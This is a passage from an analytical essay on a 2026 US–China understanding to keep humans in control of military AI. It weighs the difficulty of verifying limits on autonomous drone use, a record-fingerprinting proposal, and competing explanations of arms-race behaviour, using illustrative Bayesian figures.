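China's official account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". Neither this nor Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account mentions military decisions. In the Chinese version, Trump proposes more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy, while Xi uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

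Xi's sentence is broad enough to include weapons, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. But Beijing put the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons in writing, and it hasn't done the same for the one on drones. A Chinese official could later cite Beijing's account of the meeting to deny that Xi had accepted any limit on drones.

The two leaders also differed publicly on regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

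Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen for a three-way meeting on the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, none of which concerns AI. The three presidents repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration includes no steps to limit arsenals.

Trump's remarks that morning revealed more about how a real limit might work. He told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had asked in reply whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. He called that "a hard thing". The Arms Control Association also noted that Xi's published statement left out China's usual demand for deep American cuts before any arms control talks. Trump's retelling may not be accurate, but an exchange like that would be good evidence of reaction,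 because each side's restraint would depend on the other's. That kind of exchange is conceivable for warheads because both sides can count them. Nobody has reported a similar offer for drones or military software.

### Checking that a human was involved

The Shenzhen understanding restricts how the two armies use AI, but not what they build. China has favoured this approach before. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons so narrowly that few armies would want them, for instance as ones that nobody can switch off once they have started.

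A limit on use is much harder to check than a limit on numbers. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. A limit on use gives inspectors nothing equivalent to count, because a change in settings can let a drone that once waited for an operator's approval fire by itself, and the drone looks the same before and after.

It's also unclear how much a person has to do to be "involved". An officer might study each target, or might approve a whole area for drones to search over the next hour. Maven's 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran average about one every three minutes. Many people presumably shared the work, and the Pentagon could truthfully say that humans were involved, but that doesn't show how closely anyone examined each target. Rendall and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on a machine's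 judgement in a crisis, and an officer who approves everything on the screen adds very little control.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed one partial solution. Armies would keep a detailed record of every attack, showing the operator's actions and the data the operator saw. They would keep the record secret but immediately give an international body a short digital fingerprint calculated from it. If another country later challenged an attack, the army would hand over the record, and inspectors could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the record since.

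This would avoid exposing the weapon's code, which is the usual objection to inspections. But it only works for attacks that the army admits to, and it can't prove that a drone lacks an autonomous mode kept in reserve for a major war, when the pressure to automate for speed would be greatest. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control agreements, though each side would then need to trust the monitor.

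Neither country has much reason to break the understanding in peacetime, so years of apparent compliance would show little about how either would behave in a conflict over Taiwan.

### What each explanation predicted

The security dilemma predicts that two frightened states will look for ways to reassure each other, and will find this easiest where neither gains from going first. The nuclear understanding of 2024 fits this well. So does the incident channel, because both countries lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. But restraint that nobody can see shouldn't reduce fear much, so the theory also predicts that both sides will keep building drones despite an unverified promise, as they are doing.

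If bureaucratic momentum drives the competition, any agreements should threaten no programme. The Shenzhen understanding cancels no contracts and closes no offices. The Pentagon could accept most versions of it without changing its rules, because a 2012 directive, revised in 2023, already required commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On this view, the leaders agreed to the only kind of limit that their own organisations had no reason to oppose.

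If perceived gaps drive the competition, each side should resist any limit that might make it lose a lead or keep it from catching up. Bessent's interview fits this explanation fairly well. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and thought China was probably "many years behind" in chips. He also insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". On Monday of the same week, the Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies rent.

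All three explanations fit what happened, so it favours none of them by much. Suppose an observer first gives each explanation a one in three chance of being the main cause. The observer also thinks an understanding like Shenzhen's was 60 percent likely if the security dilemma is the main cause, and 50 percent likely if either of the others is. The chance that the security dilemma is the main cause then rises from 33 percent to 37.5 percent.

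A verified cut in drone spending by both countries would be much stronger evidence, because a government has many reasons to say that humans should stay in charge but few to give up weapons it has paid for. To use invented percentages, if such a cut were 30 percent likely under the security dilemma, 10 percent under a perceived gap and 3 percent under momentum, seeing it would raise the same observer's confidence in the security dilemma to about 70 percent.

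The understanding could still change behaviour later. In Richardson's terms, it does not change *x* or *y* but might lower *k*, the strength of each side's reaction. In the invented example, reducing *k* from 0.2 to 0.15 would cut the first country's growth from 10 to 5.

The next American budget won't be a fair test of that. Congress was already refusing most of the Pentagon's drone request before the leaders met in Shenzhen, so low spending in fiscal 2027 would have an explanation unrelated to China. The Chinese defence budget in March 2027 will be a little more informative, though it covers far more than AI and has grown at almost the same rate for years. The orders each army gives its own forces may show more. In his January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put speed ahead of careful alignment, and the planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command are now deciding how it will fight. If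 they write a requirement for human approval into its rules and accept slower weapons as a result, the Pentagon will have given something up to keep the promise made in Shenzhen.
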